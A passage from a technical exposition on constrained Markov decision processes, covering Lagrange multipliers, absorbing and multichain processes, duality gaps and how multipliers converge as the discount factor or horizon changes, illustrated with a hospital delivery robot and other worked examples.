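The hospital may not want a plan that puts all the collisions in the last step. It could instead limit expected collisions to 0.14 at each of the three steps, which keeps the total limit at 0.42. Efroni and colleagues allow several budgets, each with its own cost function that can vary by step, so a limit at step 2 is a budget whose cost function is zero at steps 1 and 3. In the dual, each step has its own multiplier $\lambda_h$, and the penalty at step h is $\lambda_h c(s,a)$.

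| Constraint | Probability of a fast step at h = 1, 2, 3 | Deliveries | Multiplier at h = 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 in total | 0, 0, 0.6 | 3.48 | 1.14, 1.14, 1.14 |
| 0.14 at each step | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.30 | 0.35, 0.67, 1.14 |
| 0.14 at steps 1 and 2, no limit at step 3 | 0.2, 0.10, 0.97 | 3.91 | 0.53, 0.29, 0 |

The multipliers in the second row reflect the consequences of a jam. A fast step always adds 0.8 deliveries at first. At step 2 it also has a 1/3 chance of making the robot miss the last delivery, which reduces the gain to 0.47 deliveries for 0.7 collisions, or 0.67 per collision. At step 1 a jam can last through both remaining steps, and the gain falls to 0.24 deliveries, or 0.35 per collision. With a single budget, the robot would never use any of it at step 1 for so small a gain, but the separate limits prevent it from saving that step's allowance for later.

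At the margin, this robot gives up 0.35 deliveries to avoid a collision at step 1 and 1.14 to avoid one at step 3. The three limits are identical, but the rates differ because the same limit restricts the robot more at some steps than at others. The higher rate at step 3 therefore doesn't mean that the designer cared three times as much about late collisions. In the third row, which has no limit at step 3, the rate at that step is zero, and the rates fall over the shift instead of rising.

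The differences also show where the limits reduce the reward. Moving 0.01 of allowance from step 1 to step 3 in the second row would add about 0.008 deliveries. If the hospital set the limits to 0, 0 and 0.42, the robot would follow the same policy as under the single budget, and 1.14 would again be a valid multiplier at every step. The best reward under a single budget is never lower than under limits with the same sum, because every policy that meets the limits also meets the budget.

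Separate limits can also require more randomness. By the same corner argument as in the discounted case, a single budget requires at most one extra action across all states and steps, while T separate limits may require as many as T. In the second row, the robot randomizes at every step.

Efroni and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers using any policy that satisfies every limit with slack. The sum can't exceed the reward that policy gives up, compared with the optimum, divided by its smallest slack. The robot that always drives slowly makes 3 deliveries without collisions, so the cap is 0.48/0.42 = 8/7 for the single budget and 0.302/0.14 = 2.16 for the three equal limits. Both caps are exact here. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a race car that must stay on the track, where an arbitrarily slow car provides the slack. The cap is still valid there, but it is loose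 because the slow car performs poorly.

### Ending at a random time

Many processes end at a time that nobody fixes in advance. A robot's shift may end when its battery fails, and a landlord stops considering offers once the house is sold. The usual model adds an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which has no rewards or costs. Rewards and costs before the process reaches that state are not discounted.

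Now let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s before the end. The flow constraint is

$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=\rho(s')+\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\qquad\text{for every }s'\text{ except the end state.}$$

The weights again form a single layer, because the state now contains everything relevant about how much time is left. The equation has no discount factor, but weight still leaves through transitions into the end state. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, recall that the discounted problem is a special case in which the process ends with probability 1−γ at every step.

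The weights add up to the expected time until the process ends. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows this by adding the probabilities that the process is still running at each date. In a finite model, if this expected time is finite from every state and under every policy, then $I-P_\pi$ has an inverse, where $P_\pi$ is the transition matrix under policy $\pi$ without the end state. The linear program is then correct by the same argument as in the discounted case.

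Altman developed this theory for total costs in a 1996 article and a 1999 book. Piunovskiy and Zhang cite the book for the theorem that, with countably many states, every finite occupancy measure comes from a stationary policy. In *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013) say they know of no earlier work besides the book that uses linear programming to treat constrained total costs of either sign. The book assumes discrete states and a process that is sure to end.

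### When the end may never come

That assumption fails in one of Dufour and Piunovskiy's examples, in which a landlord selling a house wants the highest expected price. One offer arrives each month, between £100,000 and £200,000. Each offer is random, with probabilities that depend on the previous offer. The house costs £500 a month when empty, while a tenant brings in a net £500 a month but prevents a sale. The expected time to sell must not exceed 24 months, and expected net maintenance must not exceed £10,000. A landlord who refuses every offer never sells, so some of the weights are infinite.

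The linear program still finds the optimum, an expected price of £167,100 with both budgets fully used. The landlord accepts offers of £180,000 or more. As in the discounted case, two budgets lead to two random choices. The landlord accepts £160,000 with probability 0.31 and, at the lowest offer, invites a tenant with probability 0.82.

Dufour and Piunovskiy also solve a version that keeps the time limit but subtracts maintenance spending from the price instead of capping it. The expected price drops from £167,100 to £160,700. The old policy spends £10,000 on maintenance, so it yields £157,100 after maintenance. The new policy must yield at least as much, so it spends at most £3,600 on maintenance. Since spending falls below the £10,000 cap when each pound of maintenance is charged at one pound, the cap's multiplier must be at most 1.

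Dufour and Piunovskiy describe another difficulty besides infinite weights. The program can have solutions that match no policy. Suppose the hospital has a closed wing with two rooms. A robot inside would shuttle between them forever and deliver one parcel per trip, but our robot starts outside and can't get in. The flow constraint requires only that as much weight enters each room as leaves it. A weight of a million on both rooms satisfies this, and the program counts deliveries that no policy can make. Under discounting, the weight would have to shrink by a factor of γ on every trip, so only zero would satisfy the constraint.

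An unbounded answer would make the mistake easy to notice, but a budget can hide it by keeping the answer finite. If each trip also causes one collision, a budget of 2 collisions limits these phantom deliveries to 2, and the result looks normal. Dufour and Piunovskiy construct such a case with an infinite chain of unreachable states, where the program gives a gain of 1 although the only policy earns nothing.

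The remedy is to solve the linear program without any budgets, once for the reward and once for each cost, and to require that the best value be finite each time. Together with some continuity conditions, this guarantees that the optimal value of the constrained program is correct and that a stationary policy attains it. Every solution of the program consists of the weights of its own normalised policy plus a leftover flow like the one in the closed wing. If the leftover raised the reward or lowered a cost, adding it repeatedly would improve that objective without limit, which the check rules out. The policy alone therefore does at least as well.

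The landlord's problem passes the check because no price exceeds £200,000, no sale takes less than a month and expected net maintenance has a lower bound. It would fail the check if tenants arrived more readily than they left, because the landlord could then collect rent forever and expected net maintenance would have no lower bound.

Piunovskiy and Zhang ask what an optimal policy looks like when the process never ends under some policies. They assume that all costs, in the objective and the constraints, are nonnegative, and that any policy with infinite weights makes at least one of the total costs infinite. Under these assumptions and continuity conditions, a problem with K constraints has an optimal policy that mixes at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies.

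They also show that not every optimal policy has this form. If an agent can stay in a state or leave it, and tosses a fair coin each time to decide, it spends two steps there on average. Under a deterministic stationary policy it spends either one step there or infinitely many, so no mixture of these policies gives an average of two. This can't happen with discounting, because the total discounted time is finite even if the agent stays forever.

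### Two targets

An absorbing state can also represent success. To maximise the probability of reaching a target, we can end the process there and give a reward of 1 on arrival. This doesn't work with two targets if the agent must still look for the second after reaching the first, because the process can't end at the first. The agent may then visit the first target several times, so the expected number of visits no longer equals the probability of visiting it at least once.

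*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for goals written in co-safe linear temporal logic, a formal language for tasks that can be completed in a finite sequence of steps, such as "visit A, then B". The agent maximises the probability of completing one task, subject to completing another with at least a given probability.

Their smallest example has five states. Call the first target the depot and the second the inspection point. The agent must reach inspection with probability at least 0.9, which amounts to a budget of 0.1 on the probability of missing it. It starts in one of two places with equal probability:

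- From the first start, it can go to the depot, which it can never leave, or try for inspection. Each try succeeds with probability 0.1, and the agent returns to the start either way.
- From the second start, it can go to the depot or to inspection, and it can leave neither.

At the first start, the best policy is to keep trying for inspection until it succeeds and then go to the depot, so the agent reaches both with probability 1. At the second start, the agent goes to the depot with probability 0.2. Overall, it reaches the depot with probability 0.6 and inspection with probability 0.9.

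No stationary policy achieves this, because the agent at the first start has to know whether it has already passed inspection. Stationary policies can come close, but they are slow. If the agent leaves for the depot with probability 0.001 on each visit to the first start, it passes inspection first with probability 0.99 and can reach the depot with overall probability 0.595. But from the first start this takes about 1,100 moves on average, compared with 12 for the best policy. The criterion doesn't count time, so the loss it measures is tiny.

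Xuan and Wang prove that the agent needs to remember only which targets it has reached. It follows one stationary policy until it reaches either target, then switches to the policy most likely to reach the other. Switching can't lower the probability of reaching the first target, since the agent has already reached it. Before the switch, if the agent might circle forever without reaching a target, it can head for one instead, which never lowers either probability. The expected number of visits to each state is then finite, so normalising the weights gives a stationary policy for this phase as well.

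The linear program therefore covers only the time before the switch. It uses the undiscounted flow constraint. Arrival at a target counts as 1 for that task and, for the other task, as the best achievable probability of completing it from there. In the example, arriving at inspection from the first start also counts as 1 for the depot, while arriving at the depot counts as 0 for inspection. The multiplier is 1, so if the agent may miss inspection with probability 0.11 instead of 0.1, the probability with which it can reach the depot rises by 0.01, to 0.61.

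If the state includes the progress made on each task, the switching policy is stationary again, but the model is larger. Xuan and Wang test the method on a grid of 20 cells with barriers that trap the agent, where one task is to visit cell A and then B and the other is to visit C. Recording progress multiplies the number of states by six, but each linear program still takes about 0.002 seconds. No policy reaches C with probability above 0.64, and the unconstrained policy is sufficient when the required probability is below about 0.21. Between these values, the policy before the switch randomises in a single cell, and a stricter requirement changes only the probabilities in that cell.

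## What changes when only the long-run average counts?

A robot that works forever and does not discount the future makes infinitely many deliveries under almost any policy, so we can't use total deliveries to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Under the average criterion, we instead compare deliveries and collisions per step. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, give the example of a battery-powered radio transmitter that should use as little power as possible while keeping the average length of its packet queue below a threshold.

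Under this criterion, the linear program no longer includes the starting distribution, and its dual has a new variable for the long-run average. With discounting we could ignore which states the robot can reach from which others, but now this affects the program.

### A program without a starting point

Without discounting, the flow constraint has no starting term and simply requires the robot to enter each state as often as it leaves it. These equations still hold if we double every weight or set them all to zero, so the program needs one more constraint to fix the scale. Under discounting, the starting term did this. The program is now

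$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\;\text{ for every }s',\qquad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)=1,$$

where μ(s, a) is again a long-run fraction of time and d is a budget per step.

Singh and colleagues state this program for unichain processes, in which every stationary policy leads the process into a single recurrent class, a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. The long-run frequencies under a stationary policy then don't depend on the starting state, and they are the only solution of that policy's flow equations whose weights sum to 1. So if we normalise an optimal μ within each state, as before, we get a policy whose long-run frequencies are μ. The policy may again choose any action in a state with zero weight, because the robot eventually leaves such a state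 for good.

The robot that can be free or jammed is unichain because it always eventually returns to the free state. Suppose its budget is 0.05 collisions per step and it always pushes when jammed. Each unit of weight on fast driving adds 1/3 of a unit on pushing, so together they use 0.7 + 1/3 = 31/30 units of the budget. The robot can therefore give fast driving a weight of 3/62, which leaves 1/62 for pushing and 58/62 for slow driving. It makes 1.0226 deliveries per step, compared with 1 if it always drives slowly.

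The answer is the same if the robot starts jammed. In the discounted problem, a jammed start tripled the multiplier because the robot used up its whole budget freeing itself. Here the robot frees itself with one push, and one collision doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps.

### The gain and the bias

To get the dual, attach a variable g to the requirement that the weights sum to 1, a variable h(s′) to each flow constraint, and λ to the budget. As in the discounted case, an upper bound exists only if no μ(s, a) has a positive coefficient, and this gives

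$$\min_{g,\,h,\,\lambda\ge0}\;g+\lambda d\quad\text{subject to}\quad g+h(s)\ge r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,h(s')\;\text{ for every }(s,a).$$

The variable g is the gain, the best long-run average of the penalised reward r − λc. The variable h(s) is the bias of state s, the total advantage or disadvantage of starting there.

For the robot, λ = 14/31, or about 0.452, and g = 1. If we set h(free) to 0, then h(jammed) is −1.452.

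| State and action | Right-hand side of the inequality | g + h(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Free, slow | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Free, fast | 1.8 − 0.316 − 0.484 = 1 | 1 |
| Jammed, push | −0.452 + 0 = −0.452 | −0.452 |
| Jammed, wait | 2/3 × (−1.452) = −0.968 | −0.452 |

The dual objective is 1 + 0.452 × 0.05 = 1.0226, which matches the primal, so pushing was the right guess. The bias of the jammed state reflects the one delivery that a robot starting there loses while it frees itself, and its one collision, which carries a penalty of 0.452. The multiplier is slightly below its value of 0.5 in the discounted problem because the consequences of a jam, which come one step later, now count in full.

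Why does g limit what any policy can earn? Add up the dual inequality along a run of n steps. The bias of each state in between appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\;\le\;n\,g+h(s_0)-\mathbb{E}\,[h(s_n)].$$

When we divide by n, the two bias terms shrink to zero as n grows, so no policy can have an average penalised reward above g. A policy that keeps to the budget therefore can't earn an average reward above g + λd. The argument doesn't require a unichain process or a stationary policy, so any feasible dual solution gives a valid upper bound for any finite process. Over n steps, the penalised total exceeds n times the gain by at most the bias span, the gap between the largest and smallest bias, which is 1.452 for this robot.

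We can add the same number to every h(s) without affecting any inequality in the dual, so only differences in bias have meaning. This is because both sides equal the total weight when we add up all the flow constraints, so one of the constraints is redundant.

We also learn little from the dual about states that the robot leaves for good. Suppose it starts the day in a charging bay to which it never returns. It can leave by a ramp, without collisions, or through a narrow door, with five collisions on average, and it is free after either. Nothing flows into the bay, so its weight is zero. The dual requires only that h(bay) be at least −1, and a larger value does not change the objective. With h(bay) = 3, neither exit satisfies its inequality with equality, so the usual test for optimal actions selects neither. With the smallest permitted value, −1, the test selects the ramp. But both exits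 are equally good under the average criterion, so the preference for the ramp comes from our choice of h(bay).

### Two rooms

Unichain processes are less common than they may seem, because the assumption must hold for every stationary policy, including pointless ones. It fails whenever a robot can wait forever in either of two places. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) shows the consequences with a two-state example. In the slight variant below, the robot starts in room A and has a budget of 1/2 per step.

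| Room | Action | Reward | Cost | Next room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | 1 | 1 | A |
| A | Leave | 0 | 1 | B |
| B | Stay | 0 | 0 | B |
| B | Leave | 0 | 0 | A |

If the robot always stays put, each room is its own recurrent class, so the process isn't unichain. It is weakly communicating, which means some stationary policy joins all the states into one recurrent class, except those that are transient under every policy. Here, a policy that sometimes leaves each room joins the two rooms.

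Let x be the weight on staying in A, y the weight on staying in B, and m the weight on leaving A. By the flow constraint, the weight on leaving B is also m. The program maximises x subject to x + m ≤ 1/2 and x + y + 2m = 1. Its solution is x = y = 1/2 and m = 0, with a value of 1/2. If the budget of 1/2 is replaced by any d between 0 and 1, the value is d, so λ = 1.

These weights describe a robot that spends half its time in each room and never moves between them. Normalising them in the usual way, which works for every unichain process, gives a policy that always stays in the current room. Starting from room A, this policy breaks the constraint because it costs 1 at every step, which is twice the budget.

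A stationary policy can get an average reward close to 1/2 by moving rarely. If the robot leaves each room with probability ε per step, it spends half its time in each. Its average cost is exactly 1/2 and its average reward is (1 − ε)/2.

| ε | Reward per step | Average stay in a room, in steps | Extra total cost of starting in A instead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 100 | 50 |
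| 0.001 | 0.4995 | 1,000 | 500 |

No stationary policy reaches 1/2. To reach it, the robot would have to stay in A half the time, which would use the whole budget and leave none for walking out of the room. When ε is zero, the robot never leaves the room.

The last column is the bias span of the cost, and it grows without limit as the reward approaches 1/2. A robot with ε = 0.001 has a 61% chance of still being in room A after 500 steps, in which case its cost has been twice the budget at every step. The average criterion allows this because the robot eventually offsets the excess in room B, so it is probably the wrong criterion for a designer who cares about the first 500 steps.

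Policies with memory can reach 1/2 exactly. The robot could stay about one step in each room, then two steps in each, then three, and so on. The moves become so rare that their share of the time falls to zero. Alternatively, it could toss a fair coin at the start, stay in A forever on heads, and move to B and stay there on tails. Both policies have an expected average cost of 1/2, but the first has that average in every run, while the second averages 1 in half the runs and 0 in the others.

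The dual solution has λ = 1 and g = 0. It does not determine the biases even up to an additive constant, because h(B) can exceed h(A) by any amount from 0 to 1. The optimal weights are zero on every move between the rooms, so no equality links h(A) and h(B).

### Strong duality without an optimal policy

Yu and colleagues prove that the multiplier is still meaningful for stationary policies when none of them attains the optimum. Their theorem covers any weakly communicating process with finitely many states and actions, and any starting state from which at least one stationary policy meets the budget. Some λ ≥ 0 then minimises the dual function, and this minimum equals the supremum of the reward over stationary policies that meet the budget, which is the highest reward such policies can reach or approach. The theorem doesn't require the Slater condition.

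The proof compares two sets. The polytope $\mathcal P$ contains all nonnegative weights that satisfy the flow constraints and sum to 1, before we impose the budget. The achievable set contains the weights that stationary policies produce from the given start. In a unichain process the two sets are equal. In a weakly communicating process, the achievable set can have holes and need not be convex.

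In the two-room example, $\mathcal P$ is a triangle whose corners correspond to always staying in A, always staying in B, and moving at every step. Stationary policies produce every point of the triangle except those strictly between the two "staying" corners. The achievable set therefore contains both of these corners but not their midpoint, which is the solution of the program.

Yu and colleagues show that the holes can only ever be in harmless places, because three statements hold for every weakly communicating process:

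- Every achievable measure lies in $\mathcal P$.
- The achievable set contains the relative interior of $\mathcal P$, which is all of $\mathcal P$ except its boundary.
- The achievable set contains the extreme points of $\mathcal P$, which are its corners.

They credit the observation to a remark that Mannor and Tsitsiklis made in 2005 without a full proof.

A measure in the relative interior of $\mathcal P$ gives positive weight to every state-action pair that has positive weight under some measure in $\mathcal P$. Normalising this measure gives a policy. By assumption, some other policy joins all the non-transient states into one recurrent class. Our policy uses every action that the other policy uses in those states, so it also joins them into one recurrent class. The flow equations for our policy therefore have a single solution, which must be the original measure.

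For each corner of $\mathcal P$, some reward function is maximized only at that corner. Without a budget, the process always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Interior measures come arbitrarily close to the corner, so this policy's reward equals the corner's. No other point of $\mathcal P$ gives as high a reward, so the policy must produce the corner itself.

The theorem then follows from three equalities, where π ranges over stationary policies:

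$$\sup_{\pi:\,J_c(\pi)\le d}J_r(\pi)\;=\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P:\,c\cdot\mu\le d}r\cdot\mu\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\,\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P}\big[r\cdot\mu-\lambda(c\cdot\mu-d)\big]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\,\sup_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

The middle equality is standard linear programming duality. The other two replace stationary policies with points of $\mathcal P$, or the reverse.

For the left equality, policies can't do better than the program because their measures all lie in $\mathcal P$. To show that they can come arbitrarily close, we move a small fraction θ of the way from an optimal measure μ* to an interior measure whose cost is below the budget. The new point is in the relative interior, so a stationary policy produces it. It also satisfies the budget, and the loss in reward shrinks to zero with θ.

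If no interior measure costs less than the budget d, every point of $\mathcal P$ costs at least d, and the points that cost exactly d form a face of the polytope, possibly a single corner. The program has an optimal solution at a corner of that face, which is also a corner of $\mathcal P$, so a stationary policy attains it. In the two-room example this happens with a budget of zero, when the robot must go to room B and stay there. The theorem does not need to assume slack because this case is handled separately.

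The right equality again follows from the corners. For a fixed λ, the penalised reward is linear in μ, so it reaches its maximum over $\mathcal P$ at a corner, and some stationary policy produces that corner. Maximising over stationary policies therefore gives the same number as maximising over the whole polytope, including the points these policies can't produce.

The proof also shows how to repair a solution that lies in a hole. In the two-room example, an interior measure with x = 0.2, y = 0.4 and m = 0.2 costs 0.4. Mixing 1% of it into the program's solution gives x = 0.497, y = 0.499 and m = 0.002. Normalising these weights gives a policy under which the robot leaves each room about once in 250 steps, earns 0.497 and costs 0.499.

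If some policy has slack, the cap on λ from the finite-horizon problem applies here too. A robot that moves to room B and stays there gives up a reward of 1/2 and has a slack of 1/2, so λ can be at most the ratio of the two, which is 1, and in this example λ equals 1.

Yu and colleagues point out that policies with memory can produce every measure in $\mathcal P$. Restricting the robot to stationary policies therefore doesn't lower the value it can approach, though it may no longer attain that value. Without a budget, a weakly communicating process always has an optimal stationary policy with the same gain from every state. With a budget, such a policy may not exist, and the learning algorithm in the same paper has to assume that it does.

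### Processes with no way back

Now suppose the door of room B locks behind the robot, so it can never return to A. The process is no longer weakly communicating and belongs to the general multichain case, which makes no assumption about reachability.

From room A, a stationary policy has two options. It can never leave, which costs 1 per step and breaks the budget of 1/2. Or it can leave with some positive probability at each step, in which case the robot sooner or later ends up in B and its average reward is 0. The best stationary policy that meets the budget therefore earns nothing. The dual function, however, is

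$$\max\{\,1-\lambda/2,\;\lambda/2\,\},$$

and its minimum is still 1/2, at λ = 1. Strong duality over stationary policies fails by 1/2, even though a robot that goes to B has plenty of slack.

Yu and colleagues say it is unclear whether strong duality over stationary policies holds for multichain processes, because both inclusions their proof needs may fail. The locked-door example shows that it doesn't hold for all such processes. It is still an open question how far the theorem extends beyond the weakly communicating case, and under what extra conditions.

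A robot that keeps track of the time step can do better. It leaves A with probability 1/2 at the first step and otherwise stays there forever. Its expected reward and cost are both 1/2. Half of such robots incur a cost of 1 at every step from then on, and the budget is satisfied only because the other half incur none. If the door were unlocked, a robot could keep the average cost of every run at 1/2 by alternating between the rooms, but here no policy can keep every run within the budget and still earn a reward.

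The program from the start of this section can't represent the locked door properly. If the robot starts in B, it can never get to A, but the program still allows weights of 1/2 on each room and a reward of 1/2. As with the closed wing of the hospital in the previous section, balanced flows don't guarantee that the robot can reach a room.

Hordijk and Kallenberg (1979), in *Linear Programming and Markov Decision Chains*, showed that a single linear program can nevertheless find an average-optimal policy for any finite process. The program brings the starting distribution back with a second set of variables. With a budget added, it is

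$$\max_{x,\,y\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,x(s,a)\qquad\text{for every }s',$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a)+\sum_a y(s',a)=\rho(s')+\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,y(s,a)\qquad\text{for every }s'.$$

As μ did before, x gives the long-run frequencies, while y describes the robot's movement from its starting state to the states where it settles. The last line requires the probability that starts in s′ or arrives there to equal the probability that settles there plus the probability that moves on. Summing that line over all states shows that the x weights sum to 1, so the program needs no separate normalization constraint.

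When the door is locked and the robot starts in A, the solution has x = 1/2 on staying in A, x = 1/2 on staying in B, and y = 1/2 on leaving A. If the robot starts in B, the last constraint forces the x weight of room A to zero, which is correct.

This solution also shows why an optimal policy may have to be non-stationary. In room A, the robot stays under x and leaves under y. A policy that changes over time can follow y first and x later, but a stationary policy can't, because it has only one set of action probabilities for room A. If x and y give the same action probabilities in every state where both are positive, a single stationary policy π can follow both and is optimal. With x, y and ρ as row vectors, the constraints become $x=xP_\pi$ and $x+y(I-P_\pi)=\rho$. Averaging over many steps under π removes the y term and leaves x as the long-run frequencies of π starting from ρ.

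*Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* considers constraints on the long-run frequencies and also finds that the optimal policy is randomised and non-stationary in the general multichain case. It gives an algorithm for computing such a policy and sufficient conditions for a stationary one to be optimal. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* had earlier removed the restriction to one recurrent class by using Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which solves a large program by repeatedly combining the solutions of simpler ones.

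In the dual of the two-variable program, the gain can differ from state to state:

$$\min_{g,\,h,\,\lambda\ge0}\;\sum_s\rho(s)\,g(s)+\lambda d\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(s)\ge\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,g(s'),$$

$$g(s)+h(s)\ge r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,h(s')\qquad\text{for every }(s,a).$$

Under the first inequality, no action can raise the expected gain, since the gain of a state already takes into account the best places the robot can reach from it. For a finite process, linear programming duality applies, so λ gives the correct marginal value of the budget for an agent that can use non-stationary policies. For the locked-door robot that starts in A, one more unit of budget is worth one unit of reward. An agent limited to stationary policies would gain nothing from a slightly larger budget, because it would still earn zero until the budget reached 1.

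### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the long-run frequencies may not describe the process. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, give the example of a process that moves from state 0 to 1, then to 2, and so on, at a cost of 1 per step. It visits each state only once, so the long-run frequency of every state is zero. A cost computed from these frequencies would also be zero, although the true average cost is 1.

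Their remedy is a condition called tightness, which prevents the weight from drifting off to infinity. If the frequencies are tight, every stationary policy has a single recurrent class, and each state has finitely many actions, then the achievable frequencies again form a compact convex set whose extreme points come from deterministic stationary policies. Altman and Shwartz use this result to extend the linear program to countably many states. *Linear Programming formulation of Markov Decision Problems in countable state space* (1994) extends the two-variable program to countably many states and gives sufficient conditions for there to be no duality gap.

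For continuous states, Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, treat two questions separately: whether the primal and dual have equal values, and whether each has a solution that attains its value. The answers agree in a finite program, but with continuous states the values can be equal even if one problem has no such solution. A designer needs such a solution to construct a policy. Huizhen Yu (2019), in *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, shows that the primal and dual values are equal for models with countably many actions, even when the dynamics change abruptly from one state to the next. The result assumes, among other things, that costs exceed any given bound outside a large enough compact set. A process that drifted off to infinity would then incur ever larger costs, so it couldn't be a low-cost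 solution that the frequencies miss.

The theorem for weakly communicating processes doesn't yet have such an extension. Its proof relies on the corners of a finite-dimensional polytope, and Yu, Baek and Lee list infinite state and action spaces among their open problems.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

So far the designer has known the transition probabilities P. Suppose instead that the designer knows only a set of possible values for P, and wants a policy that has a good average reward and meets the budget even in the worst case. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish et al., 2025) explains that strong duality may then fail, even if some policy has slack. The paper assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other under every policy and every possible P, so unreachable states don't cause the failure.

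The cause is again a non-convex set. Each policy has its own worst case, so the occupancy measures of two policies may satisfy the flow constraints for different values of P, and their average may not be the worst-case measure of any policy. The set in the two-room example was also non-convex, but adding the missing points produced a polytope on which duality held, without changing the optimal value. Here, such a polytope is not guaranteed to exist.

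Satheesh and colleagues therefore use a method that works on the worst constraint violation or a scaled version of the main objective, whichever is currently larger, without searching for a multiplier. The designer chooses the scaling constant in advance, so it doesn't measure what an extra unit of budget is worth.

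## Do the multipliers agree as the discount vanishes or the horizon grows?

For the robot that can be free or jammed, the multiplier λ was 0.5 with γ = 0.9, 8/7 over a three-step shift, and 14/31, or about 0.452, for the long-run average. When a designer approximates the average by moving γ toward 1 or lengthening the shift, λ also approaches 14/31 if the budget per step stays fixed. If the total budget stays fixed instead, λ can approach a quite different number or grow without limit.

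### A fixed budget per step

Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, sets the two infinite-horizon problems side by side with the same budgets, after normalising the discounted totals. For the robot, a budget of 0.05 collisions per step gives these multipliers:

| γ | Total discounted budget | λ if the robot starts free | λ if it starts jammed |
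|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.480 | 1.679 |
| 0.96 | 1.25 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 0.452 | 0.452 |
| Average criterion | – | 0.452 | 0.452 |

When the robot starts free, the multiplier is

$$\lambda_\gamma=\frac{0.8-\gamma/3}{0.7+\gamma/3}.$$

The terms with γ represent the later consequences of a jam, discounted by one step. As γ approaches 1, the value of the formula smoothly approaches 14/31.

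The last column jumps at γ = 0.95, where the total budget reaches the one collision that a jammed robot needs to free itself. At larger γ, the robot can always push, and its starting state doesn't affect λ.

The finite-horizon multiplier reaches its limit in a single jump. A free robot with a shift of T steps and a budget of 0.05T gives the last step priority in using the budget, as in the three-step shift. That step can use at most 0.7 expected collisions. For shifts of up to 13 steps, the budget is below 0.7 and λ is 8/7. From 15 steps on, some budget is left for earlier steps and λ is exactly 14/31.

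### Why the slopes converge

The general argument starts from a bound on the gap between discounted and average values. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, prove that for every deterministic stationary policy, the normalised discounted value differs from the long-run average by at most (1−γ) times the policy's bias span. The expected reward at each step equals the gain, plus the bias of the present state, minus the expected bias of the next one. In the normalised discounted sum, most of the bias terms cancel, and the rest equal (1−γ) times the difference between the bias of the starting state and a weighted average of the biases of later states. That difference cannot exceed the span.

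The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose the robot starts jammed, always waits for help and always drives slowly. It waits three steps on average and loses three deliveries, so its bias span is 3. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the difference is 0.03. The normalised reward is 0.9706 and the average reward is 1, so the actual difference is 0.0294.

The same bound holds for policies that draw a deterministic policy at random before the first step, and in a unichain process some such mixture is optimal under either criterion. Let H be the largest bias span, for reward or for cost, of any deterministic policy, and let κ = (1−γ)H. Write $\bar V_\gamma(d)$ for the best normalised reward with a budget of d per step, and $\bar V(d)$ for the best average reward. Then

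$$\bar V(d-\kappa)-\kappa\;\le\;\bar V_\gamma(d)\;\le\;\bar V(d+\kappa)+\kappa.$$

The left inequality holds because the best average-cost policy for the budget d − κ has a discounted cost of at most d and a discounted reward at most κ below its average reward. The right inequality follows from starting with the best discounted policy and making the comparison in the other direction. As γ goes to 1, κ goes to zero, and the whole curve of reward against budget converges.

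Two functions can be close and still have very different slopes, but concavity rules this out here. For any ε > 0, the slope of a concave curve at d lies between the slopes of the chords on either side:

$$\frac{\bar V_\gamma(d+\varepsilon)-\bar V_\gamma(d)}{\varepsilon}\;\le\;\lambda_\gamma\;\le\;\frac{\bar V_\gamma(d)-\bar V_\gamma(d-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For fixed ε, both chords converge to chords of the average-cost curve as γ goes to 1. If that curve has a derivative at d, the slopes of these limiting chords approach it as ε shrinks, so $\lambda_\gamma$ converges to it as γ goes to 1. At a kink, we can conclude only that $\lambda_\gamma$ ends up between the slopes on the two sides.

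The argument also indicates how quickly λ converges. If the average-cost curve is straight for a distance of ε + κ on both sides of the budget d, the error in λ is at most 2(1+λ)κ/ε. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1−γ, but when d is close to a kink in the curve, γ must be much closer to 1 to guarantee the same accuracy.

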